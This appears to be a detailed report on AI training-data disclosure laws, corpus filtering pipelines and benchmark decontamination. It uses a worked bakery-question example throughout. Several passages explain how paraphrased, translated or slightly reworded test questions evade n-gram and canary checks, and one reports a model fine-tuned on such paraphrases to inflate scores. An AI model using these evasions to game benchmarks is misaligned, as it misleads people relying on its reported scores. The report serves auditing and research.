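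xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, three days before the law took effect. One of its claims concerns property. The company argues that its datasets, and how it uses them, are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint. Forcing it to publish them would amount to taking its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. On appeal, xAI added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. California replies that the law calls only for high-level descriptions, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

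The company also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. It wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to that interest. California regards the summaries as factual product information that helps people choose between systems. American law treats such information as commercial speech, which the state needs less justification to regulate.

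California has the stronger case on trade secrets if the existing statements are enough to comply. A rival would learn almost nothing from OpenAI's list of broad sources, and xAI's own statement names only broad groups of data. xAI's other argument, that the law is too vague, seems stronger, because nothing in the 12 topics fixes how much detail the state can demand. If the state required enough detail to help an auditor, xAI's trade-secret claim would also become more plausible.

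On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement while the case proceeds. He treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. He did not decide that the law is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard argument on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and developers must still comply.

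In July, two AI policy organizations and a group of researchers filed a brief in the appeal, supporting AB 2013. They argued that undisclosed training data can conceal "benchmark contamination", among other problems, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). They are right about this, but a developer can comply fully with AB 2013 and still conceal contamination.

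### What copyright lawsuits bring out

Lawsuits can reveal more of a training corpus than either law does. During discovery, when each side in an American lawsuit can demand evidence from the other, copyright owners can ask to see the training data itself. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, which book authors filed in 2023, a federal district court allowed data owners to inspect OpenAI's training data for unauthorized use of their work.

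Shen and colleagues warn that a non-technical inspector might search only for exact matches and miss paraphrases. The inspectors are also looking for their clients' books, so they have no reason to search for benchmark questions. Courts usually restrict what inspectors can reveal about a company's confidential data.

Some facts become public when a judge relies on them in a ruling. The June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case that Anthropic later settled, recorded that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, which no model card had mentioned. According to the ruling, Anthropic selected books for training from a library it had built, so a title's presence in the library does not show that a particular model trained on it.

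### Checking a benchmark score against the disclosures

Suppose the bakery benchmark went up on GitHub in March 2026, and a model released that autumn scored 95% on it. An auditor with a complete European summary would first check the month in which the developer last collected data. If that was February, the model cannot have trained on the GitHub file. This date is more useful than a knowledge cutoff because it also covers post-training, although the developer must separately indicate whether the model keeps learning from new data. The auditor would still have to consider whether the questions were adapted from older material.

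If collection ran until June, the rest of the summary helps much less. The list of crawled domains would probably include github.com, but so would almost any list from a developer that trains on code. If the developer named a version of Common Crawl, the auditor could search it for the question about Nadia's rolls. A match would show that the question was in a source the developer used, though a filter might have removed it before training. Without a match, the question could still be in the developer's own crawl, private datasets or synthetic text, which the search would not cover. The California statement might add that the developer had removed benchmark questions, but the auditor could not verify this.

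To find out whether the bakery question was in the final corpus, the auditor would need to be able to submit a text and be told whether the corpus contains it. Shen and colleagues call this membership access. No current law requires developers to offer it, and someone with access to the data would still have to verify the answers.

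## How are pretraining corpora filtered, and can the filtering be checked?

Developers throw away most of the web text they collect, so a page with a test question on it may never reach the model. Most companies say little about how they choose what to keep. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. Its paper *Olmo 3* (2025) describes Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus for the Olmo 3 models, in enough detail to follow a single page from the crawl to the final mix.

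Suppose the page belongs to a tutoring site. It has the bakery question, a worked answer and a dozen similar problems with explanations, along with a navigation menu, a cookie notice and the tutor's email address.

### One page in the Olmo 3 pipeline

The Olmo team started with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl from 2013 to 2024, which held 252.6 billion documents. Its software first extracted the readable text from each page's HTML, removing much of the menu text and other clutter. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how Hugging Face built a similar corpus from 96 snapshots. In its tests, models trained on carefully extracted text scored higher than models trained on Common Crawl's own plain-text files, which keep too much menu text.

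The Olmo team then applied a series of rules, which together removed about 85% of the documents.

| Rule | What it removes | Share of original documents |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | Addresses with banned words, to catch spam and adult sites | 0.9% |
| Length | Very short and very long documents | 40.4% |
| Symbols | Documents with too many symbols or too few letters | 22.1% |
| Repetition | Documents that repeat themselves heavily | 12.5% |
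| Lines | Lines with too many digits or with stock phrases such as "items in cart", and any document that this guts | 2.8% |
| Language | Documents that score below 0.65 for English | 2.4% |
| Sentences | Documents with fewer than five sentences, or with at least 20% suspect ones | 3.7% |

The tutoring page would probably pass. A forum post containing only the bakery question would not, because the question is three sentences long. Under the line rule, the software might also delete a line of working from the tutoring page, such as "7 × 6 = 42, 42 − 15 = 27", because it is mostly digits. The corpus would then contain the test question without its answer.

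These percentages depend on the order of the rules. The English filter removed only 2.4% because it ran late, presumably after other rules had removed most of the non-English text. In the *FLUX* (2026) pipeline, language identification removed 81% of the tokens in part of a 2025 snapshot. For a German model, *From Data to Device* (2026) reports that 0.83% of one snapshot's documents passed the language filter and 0.08% passed the whole pipeline.

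The Olmo team next removed duplicates in three passes. Deleting exact copies cut the corpus by 67%, from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. Deleting near-copies cut the remainder by 23%, to 9.8 billion. The last pass deleted repeated passages of at least 500 bytes from within documents, removing 14% of the remaining text. The bakery question is about 110 bytes long, so it could appear on thousands of pages without that pass removing it.

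The tutor's email address would probably stay in the corpus. The team describes a personal data filter only for its academic PDFs. It used two small language models to look for documents such as bank statements, and removed 4.9% of the files. For the public release of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues replaced email addresses and public IP addresses in every document.

Classifiers then sorted the web pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality. Within each topic, the team discarded the lowest-quality 40% and repeated the best pages up to seven times. About 1.2% of the starting number of web documents, or 3.15 billion, reached the final mix. They make up 76% of its 5.93 trillion tokens. Academic PDFs supply 13.6%, code from GitHub 6.9%, mathematical web pages 2.6%, papers from the preprint server arXiv 0.9%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks 0.04%. The mix has no separate collection of books apart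 from Wikibooks.

The mathematical pages also come from Common Crawl, and the team used each one about four and a half times on average. The tutoring page could therefore appear in the training data both as an ordinary web page and as a mathematical one, and the model might train on the bakery question a dozen times.

To choose the proportions, the team trained many tiny models on different mixes and used their benchmark results to predict the best mix. Benchmarks therefore influenced the choice of data, even though nobody added test questions to the data. As a safeguard, the team kept four other benchmarks out of development. None of the steps described so far involves searching for benchmark questions, which is a separate task.

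### How MinHash finds near-copies

Checking every pair in a set of 12.8 billion documents would take about 80 quintillion comparisons. Developers avoid this with MinHash, which gives each document a short signature and compares only documents whose signatures partly match.

The software first breaks each document into its set of n-grams, often runs of five words or tokens. The Jaccard similarity of two documents, J, is the number of n-grams they share divided by the number of different n-grams in the two together:

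J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The bakery question has 24 words, so it has 20 runs of five words. Changing "Nadia" to "Maria" alters five of those runs and leaves 15 the same. The two versions have 25 distinct runs between them, so J = 15/25 = 0.6.

A hash function turns each n-gram into an effectively random number. For each document, the software records the smallest of these numbers. Every n-gram in the two documents is equally likely to produce the smallest number overall, and the two records match if that n-gram is in both documents, so the chance of a match is J. Repeating this with many hash functions gives the signature.

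The software then divides the signature into b bands of r hashes each, and treats two documents as duplicates if they agree on every hash in at least one band. The chance of agreeing throughout a given band is J^r. The chance of failing in all b bands is (1 − J^r)^b, so the probability of a match is:

1 − (1 − J^r)^b

FineWeb uses 112 hashes in 14 bands of 8. At J = 0.75, the chance of agreement in one band is 0.75^8, or about 0.10. The chance of failing in all 14 is about 0.23, so the software finds 77% of such pairs. At J = 0.8 it finds 92%. Penedo and colleagues compare these settings with those of an earlier corpus, RefinedWeb, which used 450 bands of 20. Olmo 3 uses 26 bands of 11. The formula gives these match probabilities:

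| Jaccard similarity | FineWeb (14 × 8) | Olmo 3 (26 × 11) | RefinedWeb (450 × 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 21% | 9% | 2% |
| 0.70 | 56% | 41% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 67% | 76% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.85 | 99% | 99% | over 99% |

RefinedWeb's settings separate duplicates from other pairs more sharply, but they require 9,000 hashes per document. Penedo and colleagues accepted more errors near the threshold to reduce computation. The Olmo team checked its matches afterward, and for most groups it did this by calculating the exact similarity of every pair.

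Even these settings do little to remove test questions, because MinHash compares whole documents. Two 1,000-word pages that have only the bakery question in common share 20 runs of five words out of nearly 2,000, so J is about 0.01 and the chance of a match is practically zero. Some true copies also remain. The Olmo team searched for near-copies separately within each of 32 parts of its corpus, so up to 32 versions of a page could remain. FineWeb's developers deduplicated each snapshot separately, so an identical page could remain once per snapshot.

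Penedo and colleagues made that choice after first deduplicating all the snapshots together, starting with the newest, which removed up to 90% of the oldest ones. Models trained on the result were barely better than models trained on data with the duplicates left in. In a 2013 snapshot, the remaining tenth was worse than the text they had removed, with more advertisements and meaningless lists of keywords. Good pages tend to stay online and appear in later snapshots, so this method had removed them from the older ones. The Olmo team did remove exact copies across its whole corpus, but it then duplicated its best pages.

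### What counts as quality

A quality classifier is a model that scores pages by their resemblance to examples its developers chose. The Olmo team used chatbot conversations, instruction data and explanations written for laypeople as good examples, and ordinary filtered web text as bad ones. For FineWeb-Edu, a smaller version of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 70B grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren. They then trained a small classifier to imitate those grades and kept only pages that scored at least 3, which reduced the corpus from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion.

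The filter had a large effect on scores. Penedo and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models of 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each, one from FineWeb and the other from FineWeb-Edu. The FineWeb-Edu model scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, compared with 33% for the FineWeb model. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it scored 57% compared with 46%. But it was worse at predicting Reddit posts, with a perplexity of 29.9 compared with 23.8 (lower is better). It was better at predicting academic papers, with a perplexity of 10.2 compared with 12.2.

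How strictly to filter is a separate choice. The Olmo team compared five ways of using the same quality scores by training 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. Results are in bits per byte, which falls as a model assigns higher probability to the correct answers, so lower is better.

| Pages used | Question answering | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 50%, repeated 1.1 times | 1.042 | 0.863 | 0.943 |
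| Best 30%, repeated 1.8 times | 1.031 | 0.870 | 0.880 |
| Best 10%, repeated 5.6 times | 1.041 | 0.858 | 0.939 |
| Best 5%, repeated 11.1 times | 1.065 | 0.843 | 0.930 |
| Best pages repeated most (the Olmo 3 method) | 1.000 | 0.740 | 0.719 |

Of the four simple cutoffs, keeping only the top 5% of pages gave the best result on mathematics but the worst on question answering. Repeating the top pages while also keeping a wider range of other pages beat all four cutoffs on every measure.

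Comparisons like these are necessary because a count of removed pages does not measure a filter's effect on the model. In *L20-Edu-135M*, Li (2026) reports that the filters for a small model kept 2.96 million of 9.65 million records. Li trained no model without the filters, so he does not credit any of them with a gain in scores.

Higher scores after filtering may also not extend to other benchmarks. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, built a filter that keeps the pages whose word frequencies best match those of seven chosen benchmarks. They applied it at several strengths to DCLM, another open corpus drawn from Common Crawl, and trained 1.34-billion-parameter models on 70 billion tokens from each version. The average score on those seven benchmarks rose as the filter got stricter, but the average on four other benchmarks showed no such trend.

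A filter can raise scores on chosen benchmarks without improving the model generally, even if no test questions enter the corpus. Developers may do this unintentionally when they choose filters by benchmark results, as Penedo and colleagues did for FineWeb, using eight benchmarks that included MMLU and ARC. Educational filters may also favor the pages on which test questions circulate. FineWeb-Edu's grading instructions specifically reward "exercises and solutions", a description that fits tutoring pages.

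### Whose text the C4 blocklist removed

C4 (Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus) was made from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. One of its filters removed every page that contained any word on a public list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of the corpus with and without this filter.

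The blocklist removed about 30 million of 395 million documents (under 8%) but 21% of the tokens, probably because a long page has more chances to include a listed word. Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

The filter also affected some communities far more than others. Using software that estimates dialect from wording, the researchers found that the blocklist removed 42% of documents classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English. The blocklist was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. The researchers read 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22%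 and 36%, respectively, were neither offensive nor sexual.

The dialect figures are rough, since the classifier was trained on tweets and may mislabel web pages. Still, the gap is too wide to dismiss, and Dodge and colleagues recommend against blocklists. They expect models trained on a corpus filtered this way to work less well for the people whose writing it excludes. Auditors could not have found the gap from C4 alone, because they also needed the removed text, which developers almost never publish.

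### Filters for hazardous knowledge

Some developers filter out text that could help someone build a weapon. This is harder to verify than an ordinary quality filter because the claim is partly about what the model cannot do. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides a good example of evidence for this kind of claim. The researchers tried to keep a model from learning biology that might be useful for a biological attack, and measured this safely with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of related knowledge that is not itself dangerous.

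The filter has two stages. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 biology documents, and the software flagged any training document containing at least two of those terms, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents. A classifier can then review the flagged documents and restore those it classifies as harmless. In one version, the researchers skipped this review and removed everything flagged. In another, they used it on the smaller dataset for the last stage of training, where it restored nearly half of the flagged documents and cut removals from 9.36% to 4.96%.

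O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with each filter and one with no filter, using 550 billion tokens for each model. The filtered models did much worse on the biology test, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on related biology text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens, over ten times better than safeguards added after pretraining.

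The filter does not stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in a prompt or found through search. None of the defenses the researchers tested withstood further training combined with such information. The models were also small, so the result may not carry over to much larger ones.

By comparison, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 mentions only classification, without describing it. If a developer added one line saying that it had removed hazardous material, readers would still not know how it defined the material, how much it removed or missed, or whether further training could bring the knowledge back. To check whether the filter made any difference, they would also need an unfiltered model for comparison. Training a second leading model would be very expensive, but a developer could run the comparison on smaller ones, as O'Brien and colleagues did. A company might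 reasonably keep its list of key terms secret, since the list could guide someone looking for dangerous material, but that reason doesn't apply to the share of text removed or the test results.

### What an outsider needs to rerun a filter

To reproduce a filtered corpus, an outsider needs the same starting text, the code, the weights of any classifiers, every threshold and the order of the steps. FineWeb and Dolma 3 supply most of this.

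| Requirement | FineWeb | Dolma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting text | 96 Common Crawl snapshots, with each document labeled by snapshot | 104 Common Crawl snapshots, plus PDFs from the institute's own crawler |
| Code | A script for the whole pipeline | Deduplication tools and a project repository |
| Classifier weights | The educational classifier, with the Llama grades used to train it | The topic and quality classifiers |
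| Thresholds | In the script and the paper | Many in the paper |
| Order of steps | In the script and the paper | In the paper |
| Finished corpus | The full text | A reconstruction of the training mix |

A written description of filtering is a poor substitute for the code, because readers have to guess wherever the description is inconsistent. For example, Penedo and colleagues describe a FineWeb rule that removes documents with too many duplicated lines. They give its threshold as 0.1 in the main text of their paper but 0.01 in their table of tested filters. They also describe deduplicating before applying the rules they adapted from C4, but their datasheet lists deduplication afterward.

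The order matters because deduplication keeps only one copy of a page. If that copy is badly formatted, a later rule may delete it after deduplication has already removed a clean copy. Running the rules first would have saved the clean copy. Developers also consider how much computing each step takes. According to *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025), DCLM's pipeline runs its quality classifier last, when there is less text to process, because that step takes the most computing.

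Rerunning even a fully documented filtering process may not reproduce the same corpus, and it can be expensive. FineWeb's software keeps a random copy from each group of duplicates, so a second run could keep different ones. The Olmo team spent about $11,300 on computing for its rule-based filters, and grading all of FineWeb for educational value took 6,000 hours on high-end GPUs. C4's creators published scripts for rebuilding it, but running them cost thousands of dollars, so Dodge and colleagues put finished copies online. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtering code, training data and models, including the model trained on unfiltered data, but researchers must apply for access to the biology documents used to produce the list of key terms.

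An auditor with a narrower question can avoid most of that cost. They could run just the tutoring page through FineWeb's script and classifier to see whether it passes, what text remains and what educational grade it gets. They could also try versions with only the question, or with the answer in words instead of digits. Anthropic has not released its classifiers, so outsiders cannot run the same test on the filters used for Claude's training data.

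## How do developers remove benchmark material from training data?

Developers decontaminate training text by comparing it with the benchmarks they plan to report and removing whatever matches. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), most developers match n-grams, because the method is simple and works on very large corpora.

### Searching for shared runs of words

An n-gram search has four steps:

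1. Normalize the text. The software typically converts everything to lower case and strips punctuation, so that differences in formatting don't hide a copy.
2. Index the benchmark. It lists every run of n words in every test item and stores the runs in a form that is quick to look up.
3. Scan the corpus, looking up the n-grams of each training document in the index.
4. Act on the matches. The developer can delete the whole document, cut out the matching passage, or leave the training data alone and drop the test item before scoring.

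A question of L words contains L − n + 1 n-grams. For example, this longer version of the bakery question has 30 words: "A bakery on Mill Street sells rolls in bags of 6. On Monday morning Nadia buys 7 bags and gives away 15 rolls. How many rolls does she have left?" It contains 18 n-grams of length 13 and 23 of length 8, and a verbatim copy matches on all of them.

Changing just L/n words, rounded down, can prevent every match. That is two words for 13-grams and three for 8-grams. If a homework site changes "Monday" to "Tuesday" and "gives away" to "throws away", the longest unchanged run is 12 words, so no 13-gram matches, although eight of the 8-grams still do. If the site instead changes "rolls" to "buns" throughout and "Nadia" to "Maria", no 8-gram matches either, and the answer is still 27 in both versions.

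Shorter n-grams catch more altered copies but also produce more false matches. Even a 13-word match can be just a stock phrase. In the Pile, an open training corpus, Zhang and colleagues found the phrase "Which one of the following could be a complete and accurate list of", which also appears in the LSAT, the American law school admission test. A page with a different practice question would therefore match. They also found a textbook definition of a prime number that matched a programming test. They point out that such matches are still somewhat informative, since a page with the LSAT phrase probably contains LSAT-style questions.

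Some developers exempt common phrases from removal. For GPT-3, OpenAI ignored any 13-gram that occurred more than 10 times in the training data, and Apple set a similar limit at 1,000. This may leave popular test questions in the corpus, because under OpenAI's rule a question copied onto eleven pages would count as a common phrase.

*MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open pretraining dataset, handles common phrases differently. Its software drops stop words such as "the" and "of", filters out exam instructions and other boilerplate, and removes from the index any 13-gram that also occurs in the benchmark's own training questions. A match on the remaining words is stronger evidence of a copy, but altered copies are easier to miss. A typical list of stop words would leave about 20 words of the bakery question, and changing only "Nadia" would stop every 13-gram from matching.

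### From GPT-3 to Llama 3

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 described searching the training data for 13-grams shared with benchmarks and cutting out the matching passages before training. The paper also disclosed that a bug had made the filter fail on long documents such as books, so some of the overlaps it detected stayed in the training data. Readers know about the bug only because OpenAI searched again after training and published what it found. Retraining would have cost too much, so OpenAI measured the remaining overlap, reported how scores changed without the affected test items, and left out several benchmarks that were almost entirely in the training data.

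Later developers kept the basic idea but changed nearly every setting. The rules below are history, though current ones descend from them.

| Model | What counts as overlap | What the developer did with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | A shared 13-gram, unless it is common | Cut the passage from the training data |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Any of three randomly chosen 50-character stretches of the test item, ignoring spaces and symbols | Dropped the test item and rescored |
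| Llama 2 (2023) | The share of the item's tokens that lie in matching runs of more than 10 tokens, allowing a few mismatches | Compared scores on items with high and low shares |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | The share of the item's tokens that lie in a matching 8-gram, with a different threshold for each benchmark | Compared scores with and without the overlapping items |

Only the GPT-3 rule removes anything from the training data. The others adjust the score afterward, which can make it more trustworthy, but the model has still trained on the test. The GPT-4 rule can also miss copied text because it checks only three randomly chosen stretches of each question. If a page copies half of a long question, all three may come from the other half.

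For each benchmark, Meta chose the Llama 3.1 overlap threshold at which overlap appeared to raise the score most. This is a reasonable way to look for an effect, but because the threshold can differ between benchmarks, a 20% overlap rate on two of them can reflect different amounts of copying, even for the same model.

### Current rules

The Olmo team wrote its own search tool, decon, and published it with its settings. According to *Olmo 3*, the team focused its decontamination on midtraining, a late phase of pretraining on a smaller and more carefully chosen mix, and on the long-document training that followed. It chose these stages because models seem to memorize most strongly near the end of training. The much larger web mix used first did not get the same treatment, so it could still contain, for example, a tutoring page with a test question on it.

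To save time, decon checks n-grams at regular intervals instead of all of them. If it checked every fifth 8-gram, for example, it would always find a copied passage of 12 or more words but might miss a shorter one. The team removed text that matched any part of a benchmark, including the training questions, because it used some of those questions as extra test items.

Other developers have since adopted decon. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a modified version that searches all the training data, deletes any document that shares even one 8-gram with any of 208 benchmarks, and logs every deletion. *FLUX*'s developers ran decon on about 62 million documents before any other filtering. They removed 243 documents, which together overlapped with 517 test items, and described the result as "contamination-free". That claim is too strong, because the search finds only exact and nearly exact wording.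 Li, who removed 23 examples from the data for a small model, more carefully called the search "not a proof of zero contamination".

Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes the removal of benchmark material in more detail than the company's general paragraph on training data. Anthropic removed documents that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark. For longer test items, it removed documents with more than 40% overlap in 20-grams with an evaluation. It also filtered on canary strings, which some benchmark developers put in their files as markers. These rules should catch a copy of the benchmark file, but they would probably miss a tutoring page that had just one of the questions with its answer.

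A filter that removes a document only when much of it matches benchmark data can miss a lot of contamination. *Infini-gram* (2024) used a filter that discarded a document only if at least 80% of its 13-grams appeared in the evaluation data. As with MinHash, a single copied question on a long page falls far below such a threshold. The filter removed 614,259 code files from the open corpus RedPajama but none of the 476 million documents in its Common Crawl portion. It removed 53,195 documents from another portion that also came from Common Crawl, so the absence of removals from the first is weak evidence that its web pages were clean.

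### Fuzzy matching

Fuzzy matching allows for some changed words. One common measure is the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words found in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The "buns" version of the bakery question keeps 26 of the original 30 words in order, although it shares no 8-gram with the original. For Qwen2, Alibaba set the threshold at a common subsequence of 13 tokens and 60% of the shorter text, which this copy would easily exceed.

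On a long page, however, many of a question's words may occur in the right order by chance, and comparing every test item with every document this way would be slow. Developers therefore often start with an n-gram search and apply the fuzzy measure only to the matches. Li required a shared 13-gram and then a common subsequence of at least 60%. *MeditronFO* (2026), on medical models, describes flagging any training sample that shares an 8-gram with a test item, then aligning the two texts token by token to discard chance matches. In both cases the second step reduces false matches but can't recover the "buns" version, which the n-gram search has already missed.

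Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *IronLLM*, used a more graded rule for a small model from the Chinese carmaker Xpeng. They matched 5-grams and gave rare words more weight than common ones, then combined the overlap of the question and the answer:

score = 0.75 × question overlap + 0.25 × answer overlap

They counted an item as contaminated if the score was at least 0.8 or the answer overlap alone was at least 0.5, and settled borderline cases by hand or with benchmark-specific rules. A verbatim question with no answer scores 0.75, just below the limit, so the formula does not count it as contamination, though a reviewer could still decide otherwise. Whether such a question should count is disputed.

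### Searching by meaning

To find paraphrases, developers compare meanings. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, or vector, and gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors a and b point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Two texts can have similar vectors without one being a copy of the other. For example, two questions about buying rolls may have similar vectors even though one needs subtraction and the other division. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) proposes an "LLM decontaminator" to deal with this. For each test item, it retrieves the training examples with the closest vectors, and a strong language model then judges whether any of them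 is a rephrased copy.

Using a language model to judge possible contamination is now an established method for post-training data. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes reducing each training sample to its problem statement, shortlisting similar test questions with two signals, and having a language model judge each pair. The developers checked against 30 benchmarks and removed the 20,671 samples that the judge found severely contaminated, about 0.09% of the data. Yang and Jiao's team also had people review what the judge flagged.

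Thresholds can leave gaps between methods. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a search for exact copies, then for shared 8-grams, then for pairs whose embeddings have a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.95. The developers excluded pairs above 0.95, reasoning that exact matching had already caught them. The "buns" version is not an exact copy and shares no 8-gram with the original, so if its similarity were 0.97, all three searches would miss it.

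All three teams limited their searches by meaning to post-training data, which is far smaller than a pretraining corpus. The compute required is probably the reason, but it may not prevent a large company from searching pretraining data this way. Spiesberger and colleagues took about two days on eight high-end GPUs to embed 260 gigabytes of text, most of it a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data. At that rate, embedding the whole corpus would take roughly 1,600 GPU-days, or less than two days on a thousand GPUs. Using a model to judge the matches would require more compute.

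### Images and canary strings

Word searches don't work for a benchmark that asks about charts or photographs, so developers can instead use a perceptual hash, a short code that changes little when an image changes little. In one simple version, software shrinks the picture to an 8-by-8 grid of gray squares and writes 1 for each square brighter than average and 0 for the rest. A resized or recompressed copy gives nearly the same 64 digits, so the software treats two images as copies if only a few digits differ. This method can miss a picture that has been cropped or rotated, or a chart redrawn from the same numbers. It may also mistake two different line charts with the same layout for copies.

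A canary string is a long, unique sequence of characters that benchmark creators put in their files. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, includes one. A developer can search the training data for the string and delete every document that contains it, without needing a copy of the benchmark. If a finished model can reproduce the string, the model was probably trained on a file that contained it.

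Zhang and colleagues list several ways canary filtering fails. Many benchmarks have no canary, and others have one in only some of their files. If questions came from an older source, that source never had one. Anyone who reposts a benchmark can remove its canary, and a student who posts the bakery question on a forum would have no reason to include it. Pages that merely discuss the canary also contain it, so a filter may delete harmless text, and a model may learn the string without seeing any test questions. Canaries also protect a benchmark only if developers choose to filter on them.

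### Paraphrases and translations

Yang, Chiang and colleagues showed that standard n-gram checks, which search for matching word sequences, can miss paraphrased test questions. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on paraphrases that passed these checks, and it matched GPT-4's scores on MMLU, GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval. Because they made the paraphrases deliberately, the result does not show how often such questions evade the checks in practice. They also searched existing open corpora with their own decontaminator and found overlap with 8% to 18% of HumanEval in two of them.

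Translated copies are even harder to detect. The French version of the bakery question shares little with the English one except "Nadia" and the numbers, so none of the English n-grams remain. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four small open-weight models on English practice questions plus varying amounts of the MMLU test set in Arabic, then tested them on the English version. All four scored higher the more Arabic test questions they had trained on, and the largest gain was from 57.7% to 69.0%.

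The experiment had no comparison run with Arabic questions from outside the test, so some of the gain could have come from extra training on multiple-choice questions. Abbas and colleagues tested ways of detecting exposure in a finished model rather than filters on training data. Even so, a filter that searched for English wording would have missed every Arabic question, while one that used a multilingual embedding model might have found them. The Nemotron developers say they designed their pipeline with translations in mind.

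### Semantic duplicates in the Olmo 3 data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all its post-training data for naturally occurring paraphrases and other semantic duplicates of items from four benchmarks. For each test item in MBPP and in Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, they took 100 examples at a time from the closest 0.1% in each of five training datasets. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each training example duplicated the test item, and the larger Gemini 3 Pro checked the pairs Flash flagged.

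Exposure varied greatly between benchmarks, even in a single corpus. Every MBPP item had at least one duplicate, as did 75.9% of the Codeforces problems. Easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have one. The researchers found no duplicates for MuSR, a set of murder mysteries that require several steps of reasoning. ZebraLogic had many verbatim copies but few reworded duplicates.

Mistakes by the judge can greatly change the share of items with at least one duplicate. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of pairs, 63% of items with no duplicates would get at least one flag in 100 comparisons. The researchers checked 190 pairs by hand and found that the first judge wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of non-duplicates, so they added the second check. The judge also missed many real duplicates, including 30.4% of the Codeforces pairs in which one problem was a special case of the other. Judging errors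 can't explain the MBPP result, because about 40% of the sampled close matches were duplicates, but the Codeforces figure is less certain.

The researchers then applied published decontamination rules to the duplicates they had confirmed. The table shows the share of pairs each rule would have removed.

| Rule | Codeforces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (50 characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3 (13-grams) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
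| Olmo 3 | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash with 13-grams | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These low figures show that reported use of one of these rules is almost no evidence that the developer removed semantic duplicates. They do not measure how well the rules remove ordinary copies, because the researchers specifically collected pairs with the same content in different words.

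### Are semantic duplicates legitimate practice?

Palavalli and colleagues do not count skill gained from related problems as contamination. If a model trained on examples of every common task is useful, its developer has little reason to remove those examples. Yang and Jiao's team similarly excluded related examples from their contamination count for IronLLM if the examples had been written independently of the benchmark.

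Removing every semantic duplicate would also mean losing a lot of training data. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item. If that rate held in Olmo 3's instruction data, which has about 2 million examples, each item would have about 800 duplicates. Removing the duplicates of all 257 test items could delete as much as a tenth of the data, though less if some examples duplicated several items. Much of the deleted data would be ordinary programming instruction.

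Spiesberger and colleagues accept that training a model on a wide range of tasks may be reasonable. But they argue that developers who do this should say so, because readers usually take a benchmark score as evidence about problems the model has not seen. They also doubt that a model trained on all the common tasks is equivalent to one that can handle new ones. In their experiments, training on duplicates of some test items often raised scores on the rest of the same benchmark without helping on related benchmarks.

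The objection is a good argument against deleting the duplicates, but not against counting them. A developer could keep them and publish how many there are, so that readers know what the score measures. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest a small, openly released model for finding duplicates, which would let different developers count them the same way.

### Why overlap rates are not comparable

The same page can count as contaminated under one developer's rule and clean under another's. Here is how the version of the bakery question with "Tuesday" and "throws away" fares:

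| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Any shared 13-gram | No match |
| Any shared stretch of 50 characters | No match |
| Any shared 8-gram | Match |
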